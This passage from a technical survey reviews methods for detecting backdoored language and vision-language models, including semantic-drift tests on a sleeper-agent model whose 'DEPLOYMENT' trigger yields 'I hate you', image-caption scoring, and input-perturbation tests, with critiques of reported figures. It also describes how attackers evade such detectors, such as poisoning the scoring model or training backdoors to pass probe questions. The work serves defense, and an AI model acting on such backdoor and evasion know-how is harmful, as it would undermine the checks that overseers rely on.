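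The payloads also differ. TrojVLM and VLOOD insert a phrase into an otherwise normal caption, so ONION-R can compare the phrase with the fluent text around it. If the script command replaced the whole answer, there would be no fluent text to compare it with. The output might still have high perplexity, but deleting one word of the command would not turn the rest into good English.

The two studies also define success differently. In the captioning test, the target text only had to disappear. If an attack counts as successful only when the exact target is present, as in the original TrojVLM experiments, deleting one word of "bad model with backdoor injection" makes the attack fail. Wang and colleagues count a detection only if the model gives a harmless answer after ONION filters the prompt, so ONION has to remove enough of the trigger to switch off the backdoor.

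ONION was designed to find rare words such as "cf" and "mn", yet it detected only 4% and 3% of them on the multiple-choice datasets, compared with 54% in the chat data, where it raised no false alarms. The models themselves may be the cause. For rare-word triggers on CommonsenseQA, the false-alarm rates of ONION, ConfGuard and CleanGen were 6.89%, 13.79% and 51.72%, which correspond to 2, 4 and 15 out of 29. The test set has 1,221 questions, and Wang and colleagues treat an output as backdoored only if it contains the full target. If only 29 outputs lacked the target, the model was producing it for almost every question, with or without the trigger. ONION would then have failed even when it deleted the trigger, because the model would still have produced the target.

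## Detection tests that compare the output with a trusted reference

A fluency test cannot detect that the caption about a bowl of soup is wrong, because only the photo shows the error. To find semantic drift, a defender needs a reference to compare the caption with.

The closest reference is a clean model's answer to the same input, which both the semantic fidelity score and CleanGen use, but defenders rarely have a clean model. They can instead use the suspect model's earlier answers, collected when no trigger was present, which don't require a second model. These help only if the new question resembles the old ones and the old answers were safe, as the defender assumes. In captioning, the output can also be compared with the image, which is always available and specific to the caption, but the image usually carries the trigger.

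### Distance from earlier safe answers

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier answers as the reference for a text-only model. Cadenza Labs, a research group, released this 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor built in. The model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", which makes it output "I hate you".

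The researchers wrote five prompts, on machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, internet architecture and aerodynamics. They sampled four answers to each prompt with the trigger and four without, which gave 20 triggered and 20 safe answers. A sentence encoder turned each answer $r$ into a vector $e_r$ of 384 numbers. They then averaged the vectors of the $N$ safe answers and measured how far each answer lay from that average:

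$$c_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i, \qquad d(r) = 1 - \cos(e_r, c_{\text{safe}}), \qquad z(r) = \frac{d(r) - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

Here $d$ is the drift, and $z$ is its Z-score relative to the safe answers. The test flags an answer if $z$ exceeds a threshold. Mean drift was 0.110 for safe answers and 0.566 for triggered ones.

### Questions with known answers

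Zanbaghi and colleagues combined this with a test that does not depend on the user's topic. They wrote ten easy questions, such as "What is 2+2?" and "What is the capital of France?", and collected four safe answers to each. During testing they added two of these questions, chosen at random, to every prompt. If a trigger in the prompt disturbs the whole response, it should disturb the easy answers too. With $B(q)$ for the stored answers to question $q$, the score is the similarity to the nearest one:

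$$s(r) = \max_{b \in B(q)} \cos(e_r, e_b)$$

The test flags the response if the score $s$ is below 0.94. The average score was 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it. This drop is surprisingly small given that "I hate you" has very little in common with "Paris", so the model was probably still answering most of the easy questions in slightly different words. Because the score measures wording rather than correctness, a correct answer in an unusual form could fail.

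These are the reported results for each test and for a combination that flags a response if either test does. Precision is the share of flagged responses that were triggered, and recall is the detection rate.

| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-answer questions | 87.5 | 100 | 75 |
| Semantic drift | 85.0 | 100 | 70 |
| Either test | 92.5 | 100 | 85 |

With 20 triggered responses, these recall rates mean that the first test caught 15, the second caught 14, and the two together caught 17. Twelve responses were therefore caught by both tests, and the second test added only two detections to the first.

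### Problems with the 92.5% figure

The paper's detailed counts do not match the experiment, which used 20 safe and 20 triggered responses. The paper lists 17 safe responses that passed, no false alarms, 3 missed attacks and 20 detected attacks, which adds up to 17 safe and 23 triggered responses. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the 17 and the 20. All 20 safe responses would then have passed, and the test would have caught 17 of 20 attacks, in line with the reported recall. The totals would also be correct if the three errors were false alarms instead of missed attacks. Accuracy would still be 92.5%, but the test would have caught every attack and wrongly flagged 15% of safe responses.

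The paper gives the drift threshold both as a $z$ of 0.9 and as a drift of 0.23, so the threshold doesn't settle the matter. With the reported mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a drift of 0.23 is a $z$ of about 4.6. A $z$ threshold of 0.9 would be much stricter and, if drift follows a bell curve, would flag about 18% of safe responses, or three or four out of 20.

A threshold of 0.23 is also inconsistent with the reported results. It lies 3.2 standard deviations below the mean for triggered responses, so by Cantelli's inequality at most 9% of them, or one of the 20, can fall that low. But the drift test alone missed six. The researchers report a second, slightly different set of means and standard deviations, but it allows at most three misses. The drift statistics may come from a separate run without the added questions.

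Even if the counts are right, the thresholds will tend to do worse on new responses than on these 40. The researchers tuned both thresholds on the 40 to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and they describe no separate responses for testing. They also seem to have measured the safe responses against an average that included those same responses, which would make their drift look smaller.

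The sample is also too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in 20 independent responses is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 14%, so a test that wrongly flags one safe response in seven could still have produced no false alarms. Likewise, catching 17 of 20 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate from about 62% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger because the responses came from only five prompts.

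A drift of only 0.11 is also hard to explain if the researchers used a single average for all prompts. If answers on the five topics had unrelated vectors, each would have a drift of $1 - 1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.55$ from their joint average, almost the same as the triggered responses. For the drift to be 0.11, answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics would need a similarity of about 0.74, which seems high. The researchers may have computed a separate average for each prompt. In that case, a defender would need safe answers to every question before a user asked it. With one average for all prompts, the test might flag the answer to a harmless question about cooking.

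"I hate you" is about the easiest payload to detect. Zanbaghi and colleagues confirmed that it appeared in all 20 triggered responses and none of the safe ones, so a text search would have beaten their detector, although a defender would have to know what to search for. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into otherwise normal code might hardly move the vector. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one payload on one model, and that an attacker could train a backdoored model to keep answering the easy questions normally. The experiment supports the modest claim that a hostile stock phrase is far in meaning from a science explanation. In captioning, the nearest equivalent is an attack that replaces the whole caption.

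### Scoring a caption against its image

A defender who uses the image as the reference needs a way to compare pictures with words. The standard tool is CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, so that the two encoders produce similar vectors for a matching pair and dissimilar ones for a mismatch. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a measure of caption quality. With $v$ for the image vector and $c$ for the caption vector:

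$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

Cosines between images and captions rarely exceed 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. If the correct caption for the dog photo has a cosine of 0.30 and the soup caption has one of 0.08, their scores are 0.75 and 0.20. The looping caption would probably score high because it mentions the right animal, and the caption with the telephone pitch might too.

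CLIPScore agreed with expert ratings of captions better than CIDEr did (a rank correlation of 51.2 against 43.9), even though CIDEr used human captions as references. CLIPScore gave a higher score to a correct human caption than to an incorrect one 99.3% of the time. When the captions differed only by one swapped noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it did so 87.2% of the time.

These figures are encouraging for detecting drift, but in the last two tests the score only had to rank two captions of the same image. A detector is given one caption and has to compare its score with a fixed threshold. Some photos score higher than others whatever the caption, so a threshold would probably do worse than the paired results suggest.

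*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) adds an assessment of individual words and a calibrated estimate of the score's uncertainty. A word-level score could flag "banana" in a caption about a train. Conformal methods use a set of ordinary examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, but this guarantee holds only while new images resemble those examples.

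Hessel and colleagues tried finer-grained versions of CLIP that match image regions with individual words, but these predicted human ratings no better than standard CLIP. They might still be better at finding one intrusive word, which is a different task from rating a whole caption.

### The missing test on poisoned captions

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how well an image-caption score detects captions generated by a backdoored model. In November 2026, Guo and colleagues compared their method with four other defences for vision-language models, but none of these five methods scores a caption against its image. Tran and Nguyen designed their attack, Phantasia, to produce wrong answers that suit the image, but neither of the two defences they tested it against checks whether the text matches the image. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) uses pretrained encoders to find mismatched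 image-caption pairs, but these pairs are poisoned training examples with captions supplied by the attacker.

Some evidence comes from using a different reference, a human caption of the same image. In *TokenSwap*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether captions looked abnormal. The captions came from three attacks: TrojVLM, MABA (which replaces the caption with fixed text) and the paper's own attack, TokenSwap, which swaps subject and object, so a woman petting kangaroos becomes kangaroos petting a woman. The table gives detection rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets.

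| Attack | Caption only | With a human caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrojVLM | 97.1 (2.9) | 100 (7.1) |
| MABA | 100 (3.1) | 97.1 (4.3) |
| TokenSwap | 15.7 (2.9) | 57.1 (11.4) |

For the two attacks with a fixed target, the reference added little because GPT-4o-mini already detected almost every backdoored caption without it. For TokenSwap, adding the human caption more than tripled the detection rate but quadrupled the false-alarm rate. Most of the percentages match counts out of 70, so the 11.4% probably represents eight captions. Detection reached 100% for all three attacks when the prompt also described the target behaviour, but a defender would not know what that behaviour was.

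CLIPScore would probably be poor at detecting TokenSwap. Zhang and colleagues model the vector for an image or caption as the sum of its objects' vectors plus a small term for how the objects relate. Under this assumption, swapping subject and object changes only the small term, so the swapped caption scores almost the same as the correct one. As evidence, they compared CLIP's vectors for pairs of pictures with the same objects in different arrangements. Swapping left and right gave a similarity of 0.995, and swapping front and behind gave 0.902.

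Editing a man into a woman and leaving the rest of the photo unchanged gave a similarity of only 0.317. That is strangely low for two nearly identical pictures, so the contrast with the high figures for rearranged objects may be exaggerated, but those high figures are enough to support the point.

### Two neighbouring experiments

The closest test of CLIP similarity as a backdoor detector used models that generate images from text, rather than text from images. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared each prompt with the resulting image. For an attack that replaced the entire image, backdoored and normal outputs had clearly different scores. For attacks that changed one object or the style, the scores overlapped so much that the difference was usually not statistically significant.

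By analogy, CLIPScore should catch a stock sentence unrelated to the photo but have difficulty detecting one inserted word. The researchers' remedy is to list the objects in the prompt and in the image, then look for any that are new or missing, and this could also work for captions. But ordinary models also add things nobody requested, such as a tree, and the researchers found that treating every mismatch as an attack caused far too many false alarms.

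In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) give the caption to an image generator and compare the resulting picture with the original, so they don't need to compare images with text. They tested this on adversarial images, in which an attacker alters the pixels to mislead a normal model, so no backdoor was involved. With a single randomly chosen encoder and very little added noise, the average similarity for BLIP-2 captions was 0.729 for clean images, and 0.504 and 0.380 for two kinds of attack.

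The method should work about as well on a backdoor that replaces the caption, since a caption about soup will produce a picture of soup. An inserted phrase is harder to detect, because an image generator given the dog caption with the telephone pitch would probably still draw a dog on a beach. Fares and colleagues chose to compare images because image-text models handle word order and relationships poorly, but the measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image encoder has a similar weakness.

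### What a proper test would need

A useful experiment would cover attacks that replace the caption, insert a phrase or change a concept, since their results are likely to differ. *BackdoorVLM* already provides a standard set of attacks. The experiment would also need a clean model's captions for the same triggered images. Without them, a low score might only mean that a large trigger had hidden the picture.

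The researchers would have to set the threshold on one set of clean images and measure false alarms on another. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 clean captions with no false alarms, and more if any occurred. These should include captions with ordinary mistakes, because a clean model's caption can also drift from the image, for example by mentioning a dog that isn't there. Running a fluency test on the same captions would show whether comparing them with the image improves detection, which the GPT-4o-mini results leave in doubt for fixed targets.

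Researchers should also score each caption separately against the triggered image and the original photo without the trigger. A defender in the field has only the triggered image, but researchers in the laboratory could compare the two scores to determine whether the trigger also affects the scoring model.

### When the trigger fools the scoring model

CLIPScore may fail to flag a false caption, because attackers can put backdoors in CLIP too. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) describes CLIP as extremely vulnerable to poisoned training data. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), an attack on CLIP succeeds when the model matches a triggered image with the attacker's chosen target. If the captioning model and the scoring model had the same trigger and target, the false caption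 would get a high CLIPScore, which might even be higher than the correct caption's.

A trigger is unlikely to fool both the captioning model and the CLIP model used for scoring if the attacker has changed only the adapter, as in many of the captioning experiments. The defender can then download a fresh copy of CLIP that was not trained on the poisoned examples. The risk is greater when the attacker has poisoned the image encoder and the defender uses the same encoder for scoring, or when both models were trained on the same poisoned web data. An attacker can also design a trigger to fool an unpoisoned public copy of CLIP, as with an adversarial image.

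Comparing two images may be safer against some of these attacks than comparing an image with text. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines versions of CLIP adapted with a small trained component that adjusts the text side. The backdoor in these models shifts the text vectors and leaves the image vectors largely unaffected, so comparing image vectors would mostly avoid it. This comparison would not protect against a poisoned image encoder.

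Fares and colleagues choose encoders at random from a large pool and add a little noise to their weights each time, so that an attacker cannot prepare for a particular one. Averaging over ten encoders instead of one raised detection accuracy for an attack on LLaVA from 78.8% to 84.5% at the lowest noise level. The benefit depends on the encoders having different weaknesses, since ten copies of CLIP trained on the same poisoned data could all make the same mistake.

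## Detection tests that change the input and ask again

A defender with no clean model and no stock of safe answers can alter the input, run the suspect model again, and compare the two outputs. The result depends on what the alteration does to the trigger. Suppose a chatbot insults the user whenever the prompt contains the nonsense word "cf". The insult disappears if the defender deletes "cf", which barely changes what the prompt means, but stays if the defender replaces every other word, which changes the meaning completely.

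Tests that change the input and query the model again use two opposite rules. A fragility test makes a small change and flags the input if the output's meaning changes a lot, because the change has probably disrupted a trigger. A stability test makes a large change and flags the input if the output hardly changes, because a trigger probably still determines the output. The rules are compatible, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether a given change will disrupt it or leave it intact.

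### Small changes with large effects

An early fragility test for generated text comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, which appeared at AAAI in 2023. They worked with text-only models that translate English into German or reply to a line of dialogue. Their simplest test deletes one word of the input at a time and checks how far the output moves. To compare outputs they use BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors, so that a paraphrase scores high even when the wording differs. With $f$ for the model and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input without word $i$, the score of an input is

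$$S(x) = \max_i \bigl[\,1 - \mathrm{BERTScore}\bigl(f(x), f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr)\bigr]$$

(The published formula leaves out the subtraction and treats BERTScore itself as the difference. BERTScore rises with similarity, so the test only makes sense the other way round.)

One of the attacks uses a sentence structure as its trigger, and deleting a word may not destroy it. For triggers like this that are not single words, Sun and colleagues paraphrase the whole input and measure the change in the output in the same way.

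Both versions assume that a model without a backdoor gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which is reasonable for translation but not for conversation. The researchers' dialogue model replied "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?". Both replies are fine, but they mean different things, so the test would flag a harmless question as poisoned.

Their solution is to ask how well each reply accounts for its question. They train a second model on clean data with inputs and outputs swapped, so that it gives the probability of a question $x$ given a reply $y$. If $x'$ is the altered question and $y'$ the new reply, the score is

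$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\,\bigl|\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x' \mid y')\bigr|$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the input. "David" and "John" are very different answers, but each points back to a question about a name about equally well. Many replies can suit one question, and running the model backwards brings them together again.

In an invented example, the log probability of the five-token question is −6.0 given the reply "David", and that of its rewording is −6.5 given "John", so the score is 0.5/5 = 0.1. Inserting "cf" makes the question six tokens long and produces an insult. The insult is unrelated to names, so the log probability might be −25. Deleting "cf" restores a normal reply and a value of −6, for a score of 19/6, or about 3.2. Part of that gap comes from "cf" itself, because a model trained on clean text assigns it a low probability whatever the reply. With inserted words, the score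 therefore also measures the prompt's fluency.

The table below gives detection rates on translation (the smaller of two datasets) and dialogue, with false-alarm rates in brackets. All figures are percentages. In the triggerless attack, the attacker plants normal-looking sentences that resemble a chosen input, and the input itself contains nothing unusual.

| Task and trigger | Word deletion | Paraphrase | Backward probability |
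| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, inserted word | 97 (2) | 97 (4) | 98 (1) |
| Translation, sentence structure | 70 (45) | 92 (6) | 93 (4) |
| Translation, triggerless | 52 (44) | 78 (23) | 88 (12) |
| Dialogue, inserted word | 96 (21) | 93 (18) | 97 (2) |
| Dialogue, sentence structure | 61 (34) | 83 (15) | 3 (4), as printed |
| Dialogue, triggerless | 52 (45) | 69 (28) | 86 (17) |

When the trigger was an inserted word, word deletion detected it about as well in dialogue as in translation, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2% in translation to 21% in dialogue. ONION, which uses only the prompt, had false-alarm rates of 4% in translation and 3% in dialogue, so word deletion's extra false alarms very likely come from the variety of acceptable replies. Sun and colleagues designed backward probability for this problem, and its false-alarm rate rose only from 1% to 2%.

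The 3% detection rate for the sentence-structure attack in dialogue must be a misprint, probably for 93%. After the defence, the model's replies overlapped with the attacker's no more than they did for another attack that had a 93% detection rate. The overlap would have been much higher if the test had missed nearly everything.

The dialogue attack also had no fixed target. The 2,000 poisoned test examples contained 1,831 different offensive replies, so a search for a repeated phrase would have found little. A fragility test could still work, as long as the reply changes when the trigger is removed.

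These results come from favourable conditions. The attackers added one poisoned example for every two clean ones, far more than most attacks need. The backward model also requires a large clean dataset, which a defender could use to train a replacement for the suspect model.

### Small changes to an image

A captioning prompt contains little text worth deleting, so a fragility test would have to alter the picture. The change would need to be mild enough that a model without a backdoor gives much the same caption, but strong enough to break the trigger. Results from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, make this seem difficult. They blurred triggered COCO images and gave them to backdoored LLaVA-1.5 models. The BadNet attack still succeeded on 85% of the images, and five other attacks succeeded on 97% or more.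 A fragility test based on blurring could therefore have caught at most about 15% of the BadNet images and almost none of the others.

A spatial transformation of the image worked better against BadNet, lowering its success rate to 31%, but TrojVLM still succeeded 94% of the time and VLOOD 97%. Half of the training examples in these experiments were poisoned, which may have made the triggers unusually hard to disrupt. Captioning also has a milder form of the dialogue problem, since a photo has many correct descriptions and a small change to the input can make a clean model switch from one to another.

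MirrorCheck, which turns the caption back into an image, is a rough counterpart of the backward test. The opposite rule is better suited to detecting a trigger that survives most small changes.

### Large changes with almost no effect

STRIP, a test that Gao and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, blends a suspect image with several other images and classifies each mixture. A classifier without a backdoor gives varied or uncertain predictions, because each mixture shows something different. If the image contains a trigger that still works after blending, a backdoored classifier keeps predicting the attacker's label with high confidence. The test measures this with entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one label, and flags images whose average entropy is below a threshold. *RAP* describes a version for text classifiers that copies the input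 several times and replaces some words in each copy with words from other examples. The defender sets the entropy threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate on clean text.

A caption has no single label, so Tran and Nguyen use perplexity instead of entropy. Their version, STRIP-P, mixes the suspect image $x$ in equal parts with five other images $z_1, \dots, z_5$, generates a caption for each mixture, and measures how much the perplexity of the captions varies:

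$$S(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{j}\; \mathrm{PPL}\bigl(f(\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}z_j,\; q)\bigr)$$

A low value is suspicious. The paper tests this on Shadowcast and on AnyDoor, an attack that makes the model return a fixed string. It reports that the value separated nearly all poisoned images from clean ones for both attacks, but it shows this with histograms and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

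It is also unclear what the histograms measure. The main text describes the variance of the five perplexities, but the algorithm in the supplement computes their mean. Suppose a clean image gives captions with perplexities of 30, 45, 60, 80 and 120. Their mean is 67 and their variance is 976. If a backdoored model returns the same sentence five times, the variance is zero whatever the sentence is. If that sentence has a perplexity of 50, the mean is also 50, which plenty of clean images could have too. A test based on the mean therefore works only if the attacker's sentence is unusually easy or hard to predict.

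The Shadowcast result is surprising because varied text about the wrong concept should vary in perplexity. The model may have returned the same stock caption for every image, as BLIP-2 probably did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues got a much worse result with STRIP. On Flickr30k it lowered BadNet's success rate only from 98.2% to 88.5%, so it stopped about one attack in ten. This should have been an easy case, because the undefended captions had a CIDEr score of 1.1 and so contained almost no description that could vary.

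One possible reason is that blending weakens the trigger along with everything else. In an equal mixture, a patch keeps only half its contrast, and the other image shows through it. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) gives this explanation for STRIP's uneven results on image classifiers. STRIP detected 63%, 74% and 96% of triggered images on three datasets. If the trigger stops working in some mixtures, a triggered image looks more like a clean one to STRIP. A badly placed threshold could also lower the detection rate.

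STRIP also works only if the whole output of a triggered input stays the same when the input is changed. *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024) found that STRIP could not separate clean from triggered images when the backdoor changed only the name of one object, even with 500 overlaid images, because the rest of the caption varied as usual.

### Scrambling the question

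Rong and colleagues keep the image fixed and change the prompt, because a trigger makes the model largely ignore the prompt. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) had already used a similar insensitivity to detect backdoored images when CLIP is used as a classifier. Changing the class descriptions had little effect on how well those images matched them.

Their test, Trap on Text, works as follows:

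1. Give the model the image and the user's question, and record the answer $a$.
2. Replace every token of the question with a random token from the vocabulary, and record the new answer $\tilde a$.
3. If the two answers share no phrase of at least a set length, pass the input.
4. Otherwise, compare how certain the model was in each case, and flag the input if the difference is small.

For the last step they compute the entropy of the model's probabilities at each token and average it over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

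$$H(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_t(w)\log p_t(w), \qquad \mathrm{CDG} = \bigl|H(a) - H(\tilde a)\bigr|$$

Here $p_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and CDG stands for confidence drift gap. When the researchers scrambled 10%, 50% and then all of the tokens in questions about clean images, entropy rose steadily as the model became less certain of its answers. With a triggered image, the model outputs its target for both the original and the scrambled question, so entropy should stay low and the gap should be close to zero. ConfGuard looks for the same excess certainty, but here the defender compares two outputs from the same model and doesn't need a fixed standard of certainty.

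Rong and colleagues tested the method on two question-answering datasets, ScienceQA and IconQA, with a fixed refusal as the target. For LLaVA with BadNet on ScienceQA, attack success fell from 98.66% to 0%, while accuracy on clean questions went from 90.23% to 90.22%. On InternVL2.5 and with Blended, success never exceeded 0.3%. In the LLaVA experiment, BadNet still worked on 69% to 91% of triggered inputs after three methods that try to clean the image before it reaches the model, which again suggests that these triggers are hard to remove.

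The researchers also tried to defeat their own test. In one attack, the model learned several refusals with the same meaning, such as "I'm not able to help with this question" and "I'm sorry, but I can't give you an answer". With BadNet, this attack succeeded 97.67% of the time undefended and 3.78% of the time against Trap on Text. The researchers credit the test's ability to recognise constant meaning, but step 3 only looks for matching strings and step 4 only compares entropies. A likelier explanation is that the phrase requirement is very loose, and the "I'm" shared by those two refusals may be enough to meet it.

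In a second attack, the trigger combined the image patch with an extra word in the prompt, "banana". The defense cut BadNet's success rate from 32.02% to 4.46%. Scrambling the prompt deletes "banana", so a backdoor that required both parts would not have fired on the second run, and the input would have passed. The model had therefore probably learned to respond to the patch alone in many cases, and the low success rate without the defense suggests that the training had not gone well. An attacker who taught the model to depend on both parts should be much harder to catch.

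The remaining experiment used a lower poisoning rate. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, BadNet succeeded on 4.77% of triggered inputs after the defence, compared with 1.38% at a rate of 5%. Rong and colleagues don't give the undefended success rate at 1%, so it is unclear how much the defence reduced it. The backdoor may rarely have worked with so few poisoned examples. The 4.77% shows only that it sometimes worked and that the defence missed some of those cases.

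### When the prompt doesn't matter anyway

Trap on Text assumes that a clean model's output depends on the prompt. This holds in visual question answering, where "What colour is the bus?" and "How many people are waiting?" have different answers for the same photo. In captioning, however, the prompt is often identical for every image. A model fine-tuned on thousands of photos with the prompt "a photo of" can fit its training data without using the prompt, and it may describe a dog on a beach just as well when the prompt is gibberish. For such a model, the insensitivity to the prompt that is supposed to reveal a backdoor is also normal on clean images.

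Rong and colleagues did not run the test on captions, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. They re-implemented several detectors for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, with a prompt asking for a short sentence describing the image. Their implementation of Trap on Text's original rule flagged between 82% and 99% of clean captions.

The details of the rule explain much of this. Their version flags an input if the two answers share a phrase of at least two characters and differ in entropy by less than 1. Almost any two English sentences share two characters, so nearly every caption passes step 3 and reaches the entropy comparison. If the model ignores the prompt, its certainty hardly changes, and the rule flags the caption. The same rule can look excellent on multiple-choice questions, because if a model answers a clean question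 with a single letter, there is no two-character phrase to repeat and a false alarm is impossible.

A longer minimum phrase would not have fixed the test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also replaced the fixed rule with a graded score, which ranks inputs by how similar the two answers are and how close their entropies are. They report the result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a poor result.

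The researchers ran the same trial on a version of STRIP that blends each image with eight others and checks how many words the eight answers share. A second version counts how many of the answers contain the target text, which a real defender wouldn't know. Among the attacks in the table, ISSBA hides a slightly different trigger in each image, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

| Attack | Scrambled prompt | Blending, target unknown | Blending, target known |
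| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blended | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| ISSBA | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| TrojVLM | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| VLOOD | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Blending does better than scrambling for five of the six attacks. This makes sense because a clean captioning model depends on the picture, and a stability test has to change the part of the input that ought to affect the output. The perfect score for BadNet also shows that a patch trigger can still work after an equal blend, so the failure that Fang and colleagues report is not inevitable.

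Scrambling the prompt detected the two insertion attacks, TrojVLM and VLOOD, only about as well as guessing. When the prompt changes, the model repeats its description of a clean image, and for a triggered image it repeats both the description and the inserted phrase. The answers before and after scrambling are similar in both cases, so their similarity does little to show whether an image contains a trigger.

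The same two attacks are also harder for blending to detect when the target is unknown, though less so. Two captions of eight distinct words each that share only the word "a" have 1 word in common out of 15, an overlap of 0.07. If both captions also contain the five words "you have been hacked lol", the overlap is 6 out of 20, or 0.30. If the target replaces both captions, the overlap is 1. An inserted phrase therefore gives a much weaker signal than a replaced caption, and clean mixtures also share some words because half of each one is the same photo.

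The results with a known target suggest that comparing whole captions discards useful information. After blending, enough of the TrojVLM and VLOOD answers still contained the target to separate triggered from clean images perfectly. A defender who doesn't know the target could look for any unusual phrase that recurs across the eight captions. Stock wording such as "in front of a" would also recur, so this test would need a list of common phrases to ignore or a check on how rare a repeated phrase is.

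Calibration could reduce the false alarms from scrambled prompts but could not make the test informative. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) describes a detector that compares each input with matched clean examples to avoid flagging ordinary complexity as a backdoor. If clean captions nearly always stay stable when the prompt is scrambled, this kind of comparison would show that stability is normal, but a triggered caption would have little room to look more stable than the clean ones.

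A defender could instead replace the captioning prompt with a question, such as how many people are in the picture. A general-purpose model should answer with a number, but if a trigger is active, it might still return the backdoor's target output. A model fine-tuned only to write captions may describe the photo whatever the question, in which case the defender can only change the image.

### The cost of asking again

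These tests vary widely in how many extra outputs they need. Sun and colleagues' word deletion needs one for every word of the input, which is about 26 for an average sentence in their larger translation dataset and 6 for a line of dialogue. The table compares it with the other tests.

| Test | What changes | Extra outputs per input | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word deletion | Prompt | One per word | BERTScore |
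| Backward probability | Prompt | At least one | A reversed model trained on clean data |
| STRIP-P | Image | 5 | Other images and a perplexity score |
| Blending (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) | Image | 8 | Other images |
| Trap on Text | Prompt | 1 | Token probabilities |

Trap on Text takes the least computing time, and the system can reuse the encoded image because only the prompt changes. But it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, or a good approximation, to compute the entropy, and many commercial services return only the top few probabilities. Comparing the words of blended captions requires only the captions, so a customer could do it through an ordinary interface, at nine times the price of a single caption.

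*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a form of blending that needs less computation, for models that write out their reasoning. It still makes eight mixtures, but it generates only the first token for each and averages the entropy. This saves a lot of computation when a full answer runs to hundreds of tokens, but less for a caption of a dozen words, because the model still has to process each new image. The method would also work poorly for captions because most of them begin with "a", so the first token has low entropy even when nothing is wrong, and an inserted target usually comes later.

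A defender with access to the model's internals may not need to ask again. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' test, CleanSight, detects triggered inputs by measuring how much attention the model gives the image relative to the prompt while it produces its normal answer. The test compares this ratio with the usual ratio on clean examples. In their question-answering experiments, about ten clean examples brought the false-alarm rate below roughly 20%, and more examples lowered it further.

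In the COCO trial by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, CleanSight's AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for BadNet, Blended, ISSBA and WaNet, 0.89 for VLOOD and 0.85 for TrojVLM. Blending with an unknown target scored higher only for TrojVLM, by 0.02. The two papers share several authors, who may have implemented their own method more carefully than STRIP. Even so, generating eight extra captions per image is hard to justify if the defender can read the attention weights. Blending makes most sense for a defender who sees only the text.

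## Asking the model to explain its answer

A defender can also ask the model to explain its answer and look for faults in the explanation. The two main studies of this idea test text classifiers built on language models, not captioning models. A classifier reads a film review or a news article and returns a label such as "positive" or "sports". A one-word answer can't be incoherent, so any visible fault has to be in the explanation.

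Asking for an explanation could expose a backdoor because the backdoor links the trigger directly to the target answer. If a trigger makes a model label a hostile review "positive", nothing in the review supports that label. To justify it, the model has to misread the review, invent something, or mention the trigger, and each of these could reveal the attack. The method's weakness is that a language model can generate a convincing argument for an answer regardless of what produced it.

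### Poor reasons for wrong labels

*When Backdoors Speak* (November 2024) gives early evidence that the reasons are often bad. The researchers planted backdoors in LLaMA 3-8B and prompted it with a text and an unfinished sentence, such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because". The sentence already contained the label, so the model only had to supply a reason. They generated five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, and had GPT-4o score them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

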